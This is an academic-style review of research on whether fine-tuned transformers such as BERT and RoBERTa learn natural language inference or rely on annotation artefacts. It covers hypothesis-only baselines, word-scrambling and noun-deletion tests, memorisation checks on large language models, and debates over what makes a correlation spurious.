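# Inference or shortcuts: what fine-tuned transformers learn from language understanding benchmarks

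## The task, the models and the disagreement

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. A system labels the pair entailment if the premise supports the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. Computer scientists use the task to test language understanding because choosing the right label seems to require knowing what both sentences mean.

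Since 2018 the leading systems have been transformers, a type of neural network that learns first from large amounts of ordinary text and then from labelled examples of a particular task. Two of them, Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa, come close to human scores on the standard NLI tests, but both can fail badly on simple sentence pairs unlike those in their training data. Researchers disagree about whether such models have learned to infer, to exploit regularities in the tests, or to do some of each.

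### Where the sentence pairs come from

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford corpus, SNLI, the first NLI dataset large enough to make neural networks competitive at the task. They showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions, one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). About 2,500 workers produced some 570,000 sentence pairs.

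The sentences "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they describe the same event. Asking people to write captions for a single photograph mostly ensures that their sentences describe the same event, even though the writers never see the photograph.

Sentences based on captions are short and concrete, with little about belief, time or possibility. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, telephone calls, travel guides and government documents. Their corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 sentence pairs. The training data and the "matched" test set cover five of the genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

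Four more workers labeled each test pair in both corpora without seeing the original label, and the majority of the five votes became the official label. About 98% of pairs received a majority vote, but only 58% received a unanimous one. One MNLI example pairs "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The official label is neutral, but one annotator chose entailment, which is understandable because lacto-vegetarians eat dairy.

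Philosophers distinguish deductively valid inferences, where the premise cannot be true and the conclusion false, from defeasible ones, where the premise gives good but not conclusive grounds. In *A Philosophically-Informed Contribution to the Generalization Problem of Neural Natural Language Inference*, Gubelmann, Niklaus and Handschuh (2022) looked through MNLI and found that its labels mostly reward defeasible inference, even though the instruction to write something "definitely correct" sounds like a request for deduction. Some premises are questions, which cannot entail anything. In one pair labelled contradiction, a speaker insists in the premise that he has no proofs and claims in the hypothesis to have had the proof all along. The two statements are logically compatible, because he may have been lying.

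### How BERT and RoBERTa learn the task

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network in two stages. The first, pre-training, used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, with no human labels. The training program picked 15% of the word pieces at random and hid most of them, and the network had to predict the originals from the text on both sides. It also had to judge whether one passage followed another in its source, which the team added to prepare it for tasks like NLI.

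Fine-tuning then turns this general network into an NLI classifier. The premise and hypothesis go in as one sequence, with a marker at the start and another between them. The network computes a vector, a list of numbers, for every position, and a small new layer takes only the opening marker's vector, C, as input. The new layer is a grid of weights W with one row for each of the three labels, and each row has the same length H as C. The label probabilities are softmax(CWᵀ), where softmax converts the three raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Training raises the logarithm of the correct label's probability.

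In the larger version of BERT, H is 1,024, so the new layer adds about 3,000 weights to a pre-trained network of 340 million. Fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Devlin and colleagues made three passes through the labelled data, which took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. The procedure doesn't specify how the model should get from the sentences to the label, so any rule that produces the right labels on the training pairs will do.

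In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture but changed its pre-training. They dropped the task of predicting whether two passages were consecutive, processed far more examples at each step, used ten times as much text and trained for longer. Accuracy on MNLI's development set, which researchers use to check models before the final test, rose from 86.6% for the larger BERT to 90.2% for RoBERTa. Two thirds of that gain came before they added any text. The labelled NLI pairs were the same throughout, so the gain came from something other than those pairs.

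Both teams reported results on GLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from nine existing English datasets. Four of the tasks, including MNLI, test inference. The others include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable and whether two questions mean the same thing. A system's GLUE score is its average score across the nine tasks.

To estimate human performance, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then took the majority of five answers to each of up to 500 test examples. The majority answers scored 87.1, against 80.5 for BERT. By early July 2019 the best system had passed the human score with 88.4, as Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) noted in *SuperGLUE* when they introduced a harder successor to the benchmark. RoBERTa reached 88.5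 later that month. The table includes GPT, an earlier transformer from OpenAI, for comparison.

| | GLUE average | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT | 72.8 | 82.1 | 81.4 | Devlin and colleagues |
| BERT (larger version) | 80.5 | 86.7 | 85.9 | Devlin and colleagues |
| Crowdworkers | 87.1 | 92.0 | 92.8 | Nangia and Bowman |
| RoBERTa (several models combined) | 88.5 | 90.8 | 90.2 | Liu and colleagues |

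So RoBERTa passed people on the average but not on MNLI, and Gubelmann and colleagues found that no model on the MNLI leaderboard had done so by June 2022. The machines' largest lead was in deciding whether two questions from the website Quora are equivalent, where BERT had 89.3% accuracy and the crowdworkers 80.4%. Nangia and Bowman admit that they struggled to write instructions that matched the official labels for this task. BERT could learn the labelling conventions from 364,000 examples, while the workers had only 20. Part of what looks like superhuman understanding therefore comes from training on many examples from the same dataset. When Nangia and Bowman cut BERT's training data for MNLI to 500 pairs, its accuracy on the matched set fell from 86.7% to 61.8%.

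### Two rules, one answer

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new examples made in the same way as the training set. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on examples made in a different way, for instance by a linguist filling in sentence templates. Neither kind of example is the ordinary case for NLI, because people do not come across premises paired with hypotheses in daily life the way they come across film reviews. Wang and colleagues call NLI "a task with no natural input distribution" in the GLUE paper.

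MNLI's mismatched test set uses genres absent from the training data, but workers wrote the hypotheses under nearly the same instructions, so their writing habits carry over. BERT loses less than a point on it. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a similar result on sentence pairs drawn from computer science journals, where a fine-tuned RoBERTa lost only about two points when tested on a different branch of the field. A change of subject matter can therefore leave a model's performance almost intact. The dispute is mostly about changes in how the pairs are built.

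A shortcut, or heuristic, is a rule that gives the right label on most examples like those in training but is not valid for the task. Learned inference is a rule that correctly identifies whether the premise supports the hypothesis across a stated domain, including cases that are rare in training. The domain has to be stated because a model might handle passive sentences perfectly but handle "some" and "all" badly.

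McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give a pair on which the two kinds of rule agree. The premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". A reader who infers works out from the passive construction that the actor did the paying, as the hypothesis says, and answers entailment. The lexical overlap heuristic answers entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, as they do here. Both rules give the correct label, so we can't tell from the label which rule produced it.

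Swapping the two people in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge". The judge is now the one who paid, so the premise no longer supports the unchanged hypothesis. Every word of the hypothesis still appears in the premise, so the overlap heuristic still predicts entailment. McCoy and colleagues built a test set around such cases, and a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI got most of them wrong.

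### Four positions and three questions

The bluntest reading of such failures is that the models learned shortcuts instead of the task. Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Uncovering More Shallow Heuristics*, tested fine-tuned transformers on syllogisms and suggested that they are "currently not learning NLI, but rather spurious heuristics". Gubelmann and colleagues argue that the task stays the same whichever dataset the examples come from, so a model whose accuracy collapses outside the dataset it was fine-tuned on must have learned something else. Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, reached a similar view of transformers working on formally valid inferences in simplified English. Lappin still defended this reading in June 2026, although his evidence on NLI comes from BERT and its contemporaries and from two older chatbot-style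 models, Llama-2 and Mistral.

Other researchers hold that transformers can learn to reason if they are trained on suitable data. Peter Clark and colleagues argued this in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020), where they trained models on facts and rules written in English. Alon Talmor and colleagues extended the argument in *Leap-Of-Thought* (2020) to reasoning that also draws on knowledge from pre-training. On this view, the failures of models trained on MNLI are evidence of gaps in that dataset.

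Another possibility is that a fine-tuned model learns a mixture of shortcuts and genuine inference, in proportions that depend on the data, the size of the model and the length of training. Experimental results suggest this position more often than papers explicitly argue for it. *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning* (Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux, 2025) found that BERT acquires syntactic shortcuts during fine-tuning but retains information relevant to the task. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) found that larger BERT-type models did far better than smaller ones on McCoy and colleagues' test. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) tried five ways of improving BERT-based models on the same test, and two worked. Such uneven results would be hard to explain if the models had simply learned inference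 or simply failed to learn it.

Finally, some researchers doubt that the benchmarks can settle the question. *On General Language Understanding* (2023) notes that machines now beat the human score on SuperGLUE as well as GLUE. Either machines have achieved general language understanding or the benchmarks failed to capture what it involves, and the paper reports a consensus for the second explanation. GLUE's own diagnostic set had already given reason for doubt. It is separate from the nine tasks and contains 1,100 hand-made NLI examples, each targeting a specific phenomenon such as negation or quantifiers. When the best GLUE average overtook the crowdworkers', Wang and colleagues put machine performance on the diagnostic set at 0.42, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People had scored 0.80, but they were language researchers and so a tougher comparison than crowdworkers.

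These positions conflict less than they seem to, because their holders are often answering different questions: whether a transformer can represent valid inference at all, whether fine-tuning on SNLI or MNLI produces valid inference, and whether a particular score shows that it has.

Clark and colleagues' experiments bear on what transformers can represent. A single network that learns valid deduction would show that transformers can do so in principle, but not what a network learns from crowdworkers' sentences. Likewise, a model's failure after training on MNLI does not show that transformers are incapable of inference. McCoy and colleagues cited evidence that BERT can tell subjects from objects, and they attributed its failures largely to how little MNLI does to discourage the shortcuts. Gubelmann and Handschuh could therefore be right about the models they tested even if Clark and colleagues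 are right about what transformers can represent.

Whether a score shows learned inference depends on which other rules would earn the same score. The obvious alternative explanation for a high MNLI score is that the model uses a collection of shortcuts, such as word overlap. Similarly, a model may fail a test of strict logic because it relies on shortcuts, or because it learned the looser standard of MNLI's crowdworkers, who usually accepted a conclusion if there were good grounds for it.

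## Tests that remove or scramble part of the input

One way to find out which other rules would earn a high score is to remove information that a person would need. If a model still gives the official labels without the premise, or with the words in random order, something in the remaining input must indicate the label. This may be an annotation artefact, a regularity created by the way a dataset's annotators wrote the examples. It may also be knowledge about the world, or enough of the original meaning to determine the label. Researchers who run such a test still have to find out which of these it is.

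### Hiding the premise

A hypothesis-only classifier is trained to predict the NLI label without the premise, so it cannot learn whether one sentence supports another. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained one that used only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

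The cues come from crowdworkers' habits. Given the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", a worker produced an entailment by making it vaguer ("at least three people"), a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose ("to help provide for her family") and a contradiction by adding "not". Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by their pointwise mutual information with each label:

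PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The value is zero if the word and the label are independent, and positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because" with neutral, and "nobody", "no" and "never" with contradiction. "Sleeping" is also associated with contradiction, because it contradicts almost any activity in a photograph, and so is "cat", probably because many of the captions describe dogs. Length also helps predict the label, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral. Some of these patterns may come from the examples in SNLI's instructions, where the entailed caption called the dogs "animals" and the neutral caption added a purpose.

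In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI (69.0% accuracy) and MNLI (about 55%), the only two datasets in which people had made up the hypotheses. They also calculated how often each word appeared with each label. In SNLI, they counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody", all in contradictions, and 88% of the hypotheses with "sleeping" were contradictions.

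A hypothesis-only classifier can also succeed for a more respectable reason. One of the ten datasets asks whether a participant in an event had some property, such as being sentient. There the classifier scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that saw both sentences. It had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different category from a writing habit, because it is true of the world. (When a correlation deserves to be called spurious is a question of its own.)

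NLI data written by language models instead of crowdworkers still contains artefacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on such data. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models write in similar ways.

These results all concern the datasets. To see whether models that receive both sentences benefit from the same cues, Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled it correctly and "hard" if it had not. They then tested three leading systems from just before BERT. The best scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones, and 87.6% and 64.1% on matched MNLI. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on artefacts, but the scores are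 also consistent with a milder reading. A system that used only the hypothesis-only classifier's cues would have scored close to zero on the hard pairs, since that classifier got all of them wrong by definition. The best system's 72.7% on the hard SNLI pairs is more than twice what guessing would give.

Models may also score lower on the hard pairs simply because those pairs are harder. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) found considerably lower accuracy on hard pairs both for a fine-tuned RoBERTa and for a method with no NLI training step, in which an image generator draws the premise and GPT-4o labels the hypothesis from the picture. They suspect that GPT-4o also picks up cues in the hypothesis. They also found that a crude count of the word sequences shared by the premise and hypothesis predicted the labels better on the hard pairs than on the easy ones. Removing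 cues in the hypothesis can leave other cues in place or create new ones. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would turn "no" into a sign of the other two labels.

### Balancing the cue instead of removing information

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a task close to NLI. The model receives a claim ("Google is not a harmful monopoly") and a reason ("People can choose not to use Google"), and must pick which of two background assumptions connects them. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run reached 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task.

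Niven and Kao found that the word "not" accounted for some of BERT's accuracy. In 64% of the items it appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and choosing that assumption was right 61% of the time. A BERT model given only the two assumptions reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%, so they attributed the remaining six points to cues in the reasons and claims. That sum is approximate because it adds differences between the best runs of separate models.

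Their next experiment is much more convincing. For every test item, they added a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other assumption the right one. Each assumption is now correct once and incorrect once, so its wording alone doesn't predict the answer. BERT, trained on the original data, scored 50% on average and at most 53% on this balanced test. The items were complete, so a model that had followed the arguments should have kept its score.

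Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems right for this dataset, but it had only 1,210 training examples and MNLI has hundreds of times as many, so the result may not carry over to NLI. It does show that a model can score close to people by relying entirely on cues.

### Scrambling the words

A model that ignores word order can't tell whether the actor paid the judge or the judge paid the actor. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, on six GLUE tasks with two possible answers. They kept only examples that a model had labelled correctly, with equal numbers of each answer, and then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. If a model rejected every scrambled sentence, its accuracy would have fallen from 100% to 50%.

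When the words were scrambled, the models fell to 51% on the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On the other five tasks, which include textual entailment, they kept between 76% and 89% of their correct answers. Swapping two nouns had a similarly small effect. The models kept 87% of their correct answers on pairs of Quora questions altered this way, even though a swap could turn "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The same pre-trained networks were sensitive to word order when the labels depended on it, so their insensitivity on the other tasks reflects how little those tasks required it rather than a general inability.

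Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, 2021) sorted the words of MNLI hypotheses alphabetically. RoBERTa gave the same label as before in 79% of cases, and its average confidence on damaged MNLI inputs was about 95%. When they replaced the hypothesis with the premise's own words in alphabetical order, it labeled the pair entailment 90% of the time. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on shuffled text alone. On ordinary MNLI sentences, this version reached about 97% of the accuracy RoBERTa gets with normal fine-tuning, so most of what fine-tuning on MNLI teaches a model does not depend on word order in the training pairs.

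Crowdworkers who tried to reconstruct the meaning of damaged inputs chose the right label 35% of the time, compared with 77% for intact pairs. Comparing their 35% with the 79% for sorted inputs is not quite fair, because the workers saw nine kinds of damage, some more drastic than sorting. Averaged over all nine, RoBERTa kept its answer about 72% of the time, roughly twice the workers' score, although this figure measures how often its answer stayed the same, not how often it was right.

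Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, scrambled both sentences of each pair in 100 random ways, leaving no word in its original position. RoBERTa gave at least one scrambled version the official label for 98.7% of MNLI pairs, but random guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. It is more useful to separate the pairs by whether RoBERTa had labelled the original correctly. When it had, 71% of the scrambled versions also got the correct label. When it had not, 38% did. A model that used only which words were present would have scored 100% and 0%, because scrambling would never change its answer.

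So RoBERTa does react to word order, though much less than one would expect of a reader. Sinha and colleagues also found that transformers accepted a scrambled sentence more often when its words had neighbours of the usual grammatical type, such as a noun next to a verb that normally takes one. They suggest that the models partly reconstruct the original sentence. If so, some of the remaining accuracy comes from meaning that survived the scrambling. People can recover some of that meaning too. When two NLI experts labelled 200 scrambled pairs, one got 58% right and the other 38%. RoBERTa got all 200 right because the researchers had chosen only pairs that it labelled correctly.

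### Deleting whole classes of words

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, deleted every noun from the MNLI test pairs, and the accuracy of a BERT fine-tuned on normal text fell from 83.7% to 69.8%. When they deleted the nouns from the training data instead of the test pairs, accuracy was 80.7%. One pair that BERT still labelled correctly was reduced to the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a". The label is contradiction, and a person might well guess it from "not all" and "every single". Small words like these can carry a good deal of logic, and they also affect BERT's accuracy, which fell to 52.9% when Talman and colleagues kept only the nouns and verbs.

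They compared MNLI with Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset that Yixin Nie and colleagues built in 2020 to contain fewer artefacts. Annotators saw a premise and a target label and had to write a hypothesis that a model would get wrong. The model was BERT in the first of three rounds and RoBERTa in the other two. A cue that the model had already learned would have helped it answer correctly, so the procedure discourages familiar cues. Removing nouns lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the first round from 73.8% to 43.7%, and shuffling the words lowered it to 35.5%, barely above chance.

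The effect also varies between tasks. In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) extended the deletions to the rest of GLUE and report that performance stayed high on most tasks. Deleting nouns from the test data lowered RoBERTa's score for recognising paraphrases in news text by only about six points, but cut its score for judging grammaticality from 64.0 to 17.8.

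Raw drops are hard to compare, though. On ANLI's third round RoBERTa starts at 44.4%, so it has only about eleven points to lose before it is guessing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, therefore measure the share of above-chance performance that a system retains:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

The share of a model's above-chance score that remains when the input is damaged is R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c), where s_clean is the score on intact input, s_pert is the score on damaged input and c is the score from guessing. An R of 100 means the model lost nothing, and an R of 0 means it does no better than guessing. RoBERTa scores 87.8% on intact MNLI pairs and 72.8% when the nouns are removed. Guessing among three labels gives 33.3%, so R = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72.

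### Did the models remember MNLI?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied this measure to fine-tuned models and to eight large language models, which were given an instruction but no fine-tuning on NLI. When the input was damaged, several of the large models tended to give the same answer to nearly every pair, so the researchers corrected for this where the answer scores were available. The table gives accuracy on intact pairs and R after all nouns are deleted, with ANLI averaged over its three rounds.

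| | MNLI accuracy | MNLI, R without nouns | ANLI accuracy | ANLI, R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
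| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly keeps 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Model size makes little difference. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and the larger one keeps 70% on MNLI, compared with 68% for the smaller, despite having more than four times as many parameters.

One possible explanation is that the pre-training data included MNLI, which has been on the internet for years, and that the model may have memorised pairs well enough to recognise them without their nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways.

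- They hid one word of an item and asked Qwen to fill it in. When the word did not occur elsewhere in the item, Qwen recovered it about as often on ANLI as on MNLI.
- They measured how likely OLMo and Qwen found the rarest words of each item, since text that a model has seen tends to contain fewer surprises. For the larger OLMo, the most familiar items were from ANLI's first two rounds. Qwen showed no such pattern.
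- They searched a published collection of OLMo training text for exact 13-word sequences. It contained 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round, which come from Wikipedia, and 21% of MNLI's. Long hypotheses from either dataset hardly ever turned up.

Models were less robust on ANLI than on MNLI, the opposite of what these results would predict if exposure made models robust. Models were also not consistently more robust on items whose premises appeared in the training text. Of 80 comparisons between these items and items whose premises were not found there, only seven showed a reliable difference, and those differences went in both directions.

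The other explanation is that deleting nouns leaves MNLI's cues in place. To test it, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis followed Gururangan and colleagues in using a hypothesis-only classifier to split the pairs into easy and hard. Without nouns, the larger OLMo lost 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones. It lost more on the easy pairs when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes "no", "never" and the other function words that signal a label. The smaller OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern. The other five large models did not show it consistently on MNLI, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy pairs when the nouns were removed.

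The best evidence comes from 368 new pairs that none of the models can have seen. Most of the premises come from Wikipedia articles and news entries written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study wrote hypotheses for 168 pairs using MNLI's instructions and examples, and for another 148 with instructions to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 pairs combine sentences from earlier and later versions of the same article. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and only pairs whose labels matched those answers were kept.

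Without nouns, all eight large models kept more on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). With only nouns and verbs left, the order reversed in all seven models tested, which kept 42–59% on the MNLI-style pairs and 62–74% on the cue-free ones. Memory of the pairs can't explain this, and neither can a general difference in difficulty, which should not change direction with the kind of word deleted. The new pairs do not rule out that a model learned MNLI's style from copies of its training data, but that would be learning a shortcut rather than remembering answers.

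The same models scored between 93% and 98% on intact cue-free pairs. They can evidently label pairs correctly without the familiar cues, even though those cues raise their scores when the input is damaged. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that understanding a pair is enough to label it correctly in MNLI but is often unnecessary.

Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, is the exception in the table. It does better on intact ANLI than on intact MNLI, and without nouns it keeps nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). It may be working out the missing words, but nobody has tested that. The result comes from one model and the first 400 items of each task, with no correction for a tendency to favor one answer. On the new pairs, Grok's results were similar to the other models'. It kept 50% on MNLI-style pairs and 42% on cue-free ones, so reasoning did not remove the effect of cues.

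Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge weaknesses in the new pairs. Most pairs have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native speaker of English. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. Each task used a single wording of the instructions. The search of OLMo's training text covered an earlier version of the collection and could find only exact copies.

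Robustness does not always come from artefacts, either. The two researchers also tested yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, where a classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer. Large models given the questions without the evidence still kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. The models had most likely learned the answers beforehand, much as Poliak and colleagues' classifier had learned that experts are sentient.

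### Cues that a model could use and cues that it does use

It is hard to judge how a model treats ordinary sentences from how it treats damaged ones, because a scrambled hypothesis has no correct label. Sinha and colleagues retrained RoBERTa to be maximally unsure about scrambled pairs. The share of MNLI pairs with at least one accepted scrambling fell from 98% to 33%, while accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91%. Gupta and colleagues added a fourth label, "invalid". Their RoBERTa then caught 97% of the damaged MNLI inputs, while its accuracy on intact ones fell by about two points. A model's response to nonsense can thus change greatly while its benchmark score hardly changes. Learning to reject nonsense doesn't prove that a model has become better at inference, and by the same reasoning, its earlier acceptance of nonsense was only weak evidence that it wasn't making inferences.

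A hypothesis-only classifier can use only cues in the hypothesis, but a model trained on full pairs can also use the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether such a model does so. They took examples that a model had labelled correctly from part of the input, and edited the rest so that the correct label changed. For NLI, this meant changing the premise while leaving the cue in the hypothesis. A RoBERTa model trained on full examples from SNLI and a related dataset often gave the label that fit the edited context, even when a strong cue pointed to a different one. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that artefacts in the training data do not show that a model has failed to learn to use the premise.

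Both sentences remain meaningful in this test, and the cue and the premise point to different labels, so the model's answer shows which one it followed. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied the idea to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn from examples in their instructions. It found that some models trained on full inputs still relied on the partial cue, depending on the task and the data. The 67% that a hypothesis-only classifier scores on SNLI therefore measures how much of the dataset could be solved from cues. To learn how far a particular model depends on them, researchers have to test it on intact pairs where the cue gives the wrong answer.

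## When a correlation counts as spurious

Researchers usually describe correlations such as the one between "sleeping" and contradiction in SNLI as spurious, often without defining "spurious". The definition determines how much of what BERT learns from MNLI counts as a shortcut.

### Should any single word predict the label?

The strictest answer comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a language understanding task no simple feature, such as the presence of one word, should carry information about the label. Film reviews containing "amazing" are mostly favourable, but a competent speaker knows that a reviewer can negate the word or use it sarcastically, and reads the rest of the sentence. A system that goes by the word alone has learned how often reviewers use it as praise. That helps with sorting reviews, but it isn't understanding.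 Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if, for every feature xᵢ and label y,

p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels)

For NLI, this means each word should occur equally often with entailment, neutral and contradiction. On this view, any departure from one third is spurious, whatever its cause.

No real sample comes out at exactly one third, so they use a standard statistical test to tell a skew from chance:

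z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is 1/3. Because they tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, they set the threshold at a z of roughly 5, which keeps the risk of even one false positive at about 1%.

Suppose that "not" occurs 900 times, 450 of them in contradictions. Then p̂ is 0.5, the denominator is about 0.0157, and z is 0.167 / 0.0157, or about 10.6, so "not" counts as an artefact. In a dataset a tenth of the size, written by people with the same habits, "not" would occur 90 times, 45 of them in contradictions. There z would be only about 3.4, and "not" would not count as an artefact.

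Larger datasets show more artefacts because z grows with the square root of n, which makes smaller skews detectable even though the annotators are no more biased. For a word that occurs 90,000 times, a share of just over 34% for one label is enough. Gardner and colleagues model annotators as drawing examples from a balanced task and discarding some of those where a word appears with a label they don't associate with it. With two labels and a discard probability of r, the word ends up with the favoured label in 1/(2 − r) of cases, or two thirds if r is one half. This share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples in the same way won't remove the bias.

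The test flags many words that a ranking by pointwise mutual information would miss. The strongest evidence for neutral comes from "for" and "to", which are common and only slightly skewed. To see whether such words affect a model, Gardner and colleagues gave an ALBERT model trained on SNLI one word at a time, with the rest of the input empty. The 50 words with the highest z for a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points compared with the 50 lowest. They concede that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence. The test also measures how certain we can be that a skew exists, not how much a model could gain by using it.

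### Words that predict and words that matter

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all these correlations alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a favourable review. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the review favourable, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" doesn't. Only the adjective affects the label.

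A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. If the four sentences that combine "was" or "wasn't" with "delicious" or "disappointing" are equally common, "wasn't" and "delicious" each appear as often in favourable reviews as in unfavourable ones. Neither word predicts the label by itself, so both satisfy Gardner and colleagues' condition, yet changing either one flips the label.

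Eisenstein shows that even in this tiny language the condition holds only if everything balances exactly. A realistic grammar would need many more such coincidences, so nearly every word in an ordinary dataset will correlate with some label. A correlation is worrying when changing the word would not change the label, and finding such cases takes knowledge of the task. These correlations are also the most likely to fail on other text, because word frequencies vary between kinds of text much more than word meanings do.

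In NLI, the correlation between negation and contradiction is hard to classify as spurious or genuine, because it comes partly from the meaning of "not" and partly from the way people wrote the dataset. Adding "not" to a hypothesis usually changes the label. But crowdworkers also use the word when they need a contradiction, and *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that the correlation is absent from text produced under more natural conditions.

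### What balancing removes

If every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, balancing the training data is still only a partial remedy, as *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows. The paper's toy training set has four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are favourable, and "very bad" and "not good" are unfavourable. Each word appears once with each label. A model can still memorise the four phrases, and it will then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good".

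Balancing pairs of words as well would stop this, but "not bad" would then have to appear equally often with both labels, so a model could no longer learn what "not" does to "bad". If we balance every combination up to the length of the longest text, a model can learn nothing from the dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones.

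They also doubt that we should want it. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and readers should assume this unless told otherwise. The assumption is sometimes wrong, which makes it spurious by the strict definition, but texts leave so much unsaid that nobody could read without such defaults.

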